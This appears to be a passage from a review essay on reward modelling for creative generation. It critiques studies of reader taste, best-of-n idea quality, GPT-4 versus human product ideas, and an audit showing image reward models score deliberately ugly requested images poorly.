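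Wang's result may not fully transfer to fiction or art. A reviewer scoring a paper is partly predicting how useful it will be to other people, whereas a reader rating a story is reporting an experience they have already had. The result therefore isn't evidence that pleasing a minority is pointless. A paper may also get a low score because one reviewer found an error that the others missed, but someone who dislikes a story usually hasn't found a mistake in it.

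The result applies better when a developer uses a small panel to predict how a new audience will react. A single score of 10 from a panel of four is weak evidence of a devoted minority, for the same reason that small panels often pick lucky winners. The panel's mean is then probably the safer guide, even if the developer wants to delight enthusiasts.

### Whether readers have lasting tastes

Aiming to please a devoted minority is useful only if its members would like similar work again. Marco and colleagues come closest to testing this by training a separate preference model for each of 101 readers. Each model used 17 measurable features of a story, such as sentence length and changes of mood, to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher. The researchers then tested the models on pairs they hadn't used for training.

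This is weaker evidence of stable taste than it sounds, because the model may already have seen the stories in the new pairs. If a reader rated stories by rolling dice, and the ratings put A above B and B above C, they would also put A above C. A flexible model could learn from the first two pairs that A is high and C is low, and then predict the third pair correctly, even though the reader has no taste and would produce a different order the next day. A stricter test would use stories the model had never seen, or ask the same people to rate the same stories again some weeks later. The study has no repeat ratings.

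The differences between groups of readers are more convincing. The table shows how often readers in four of the datasets preferred an AI story to a human one.

| Readers | Human writers | Preferred the AI story |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Ordinary writers of film synopses | 58% |
| Creative-writing students | Creative-writing students | 23% |
| Literary critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
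| Critics and professional writers | Authors from *The New Yorker* | 2% |

Random ratings would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. But the human writing probably improves down the table, and the AI models differ too, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change is due to the readers. Business students might also have preferred *The New Yorker*. The next step is to give the same stories to both students and critics.

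The critics who compared Pron with GPT-4, a 2023 language model, mostly agreed with one another. The typical features of each critic's favorites fell within the range of Pron's stories and outside GPT-4's. Averaging these critics' ratings would therefore preserve much of what they valued, but averaging them with ratings from a much larger group that wants something else would not. A separate reward for each broad group of readers might capture most of the lasting differences in taste, without a model of every individual. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the comparison was easy. Six critics who all prefer an established novelist to GPT-4 might still disagree about two established novelists.

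Some differences in ratings have nothing to do with the text. In the business-student dataset, ratings of AI-written synopses fell when the researchers revealed that a machine had written them. A developer who ignored such effects could mistake a reader's opinion of AI for a taste in prose.

### The best idea and the average idea

Research on innovation gives another reason to reward variance. Companies often collect many ideas and develop only a few, so Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, judged groups by their best ideas instead of their average idea or the number they produced. In their view, the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas and on the average and variance of their quality.

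If quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is

μ + σ · cₙ,

where c₁ = 0, c₂ = 0.56, c₄ = 1.03 and c₁₀ = 1.54. Suppose one writer's drafts average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The steady writer is better if you ask for one draft (6 against 5) or two (6.6 against 6.1). With four drafts they are almost level, and with ten the erratic writer wins by 8.1 to 7.5.

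The variance in this argument is the spread across outputs, so the argument supports training for the best of several drafts but not a bonus for a story that divides its readers. The two are easy to confuse because disagreement among readers can also be called "variance".

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4. The products had to be for college students and sell for $50 or less. About 20 people of college age rated how likely they were to buy each product, from 0% to 100%. The MBA students' ideas averaged 40.4%. GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without examples of good ideas in the prompt and 49.3% with them. The spread in quality was similar in every group, yet GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40 ideas.

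GPT-4's higher average can explain most of that lead. If we assume that both sources' ratings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference in averages alone would give GPT-4 about 32 of the top 40 places. More polished writing doesn't seem to explain the lead, since ratings hardly changed when the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style.

GPT-4's ideas were also more alike than the students'. An earlier working paper, *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024), argued that this lack of variety limits the quality of the best idea. That may be true, other things being equal, but here GPT-4 still had most of the best ideas. A developer who looked only at output diversity would have picked the students' ideas. But the ratings were averages over buyers, so the comparison can't show which source had more products that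 a few people would love.

For *Cash or Non-Cash?*, Riedl, Füller and colleagues (2024) ran a contest to make useful products out of waste, and 259 people submitted 587 designs. An online panel rated each design about four times. The quality of a contributor's best design correlated at 0.88 with the average quality of that person's designs. If the two are this closely related, rewarding the average may be enough to get good best designs.

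But most of that correlation may be arithmetic. Contributors submitted only 2.26 designs on average, and for anyone with a single design, the best and the average are the same number. If everyone submitted two designs of unrelated quality, the correlation would still be about 0.86, because the best design makes up half of the average. With ten designs each, it would be about 0.54. The observed 0.88 is therefore roughly what chance would produce, and it doesn't show whether people with good averages also produce outstanding work. A fairer test would use the average of some of a person's designs to predict the best of the others.

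The more designs people submitted, the better their best one tended to be, with a correlation of 0.29. This fits the claim that the number of ideas matters, though keener contributors may also have been better designers.

More usefully for the question of taste, the panel's ratings of contributors' best designs correlated at only 0.37 with those of the contest's own community. Noise probably explains some of the gap. The panel's averages had a reliability of about 0.70, where 1 means no noise. If the community's ratings were equally reliable, the correlation without noise would be about 0.53, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. Some of it may be due to popularity instead of taste, since contributors could comment on one another's designs and promote them on Facebook. Either way, the best design for one audience was often not the best for the other.

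### Pictures that are meant to look bad

Users sometimes want images that most people would find ugly, such as a photograph with heavy grain and blur or an illustration of a frightening face. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audits how image reward models handle such requests.

One test used 2,928 photographs with apparently deliberate flaws from AVA, a collection of contest photographs. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption describing the content and style and another describing only the content. An image generator then made a clean picture from the content-only caption. HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, scored both images against the full caption. The photograph should have scored higher, since the full caption describes it and the generator was not given the style description. Instead, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average,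 on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

The test compares real photographs with generated pictures, so HPSv3 may partly have been responding to the smooth look of AI images. Another test avoids this problem by comparing only generated images. The researchers wrote 300 prompts for deliberately unattractive pictures and checked how often each reward model scored the image that fitted the prompt higher than an ordinary one.

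| Model | Trained on human preferences | Chose the fitting image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% |
| CLIP | No | 91% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% |

A language model decided which image fitted each prompt, and its decisions agreed well with human checks. BLIP and CLIP, which only measure how well an image matches a text, did well at picking that image, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than chance. PickScore did much better than HPSv3, which suggests that training on preferences doesn't have to cause such a strong bias.

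The bias can carry over to image generators. With one generator trained partly on HPSv2.1 scores, asking for an unattractive picture made no difference or backfired about 64% of the time.

How HPSv3's developers chose their data may have contributed to the bias. Annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists to take part, and the developers kept only pairs of images on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. This removes noise, but it also removes the pictures that some people love and others dislike. A developer who fitted an upper quantile to the remaining data would have almost no disagreement to learn from. Guo and colleagues didn't retrain the model without these filters, so we don't know how much of the bias the filters explain.

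The audit also doesn't show that the photographs divided viewers, because nobody rated them for it. AVA's own ratings could help show whether they did. If a blurred portrait received both 10s and 1s, an upper-quantile reward might keep it from being scored low. If nearly everyone gave it a 3, no quantile would help, and the reward model would have to give more weight to what the user asked for.
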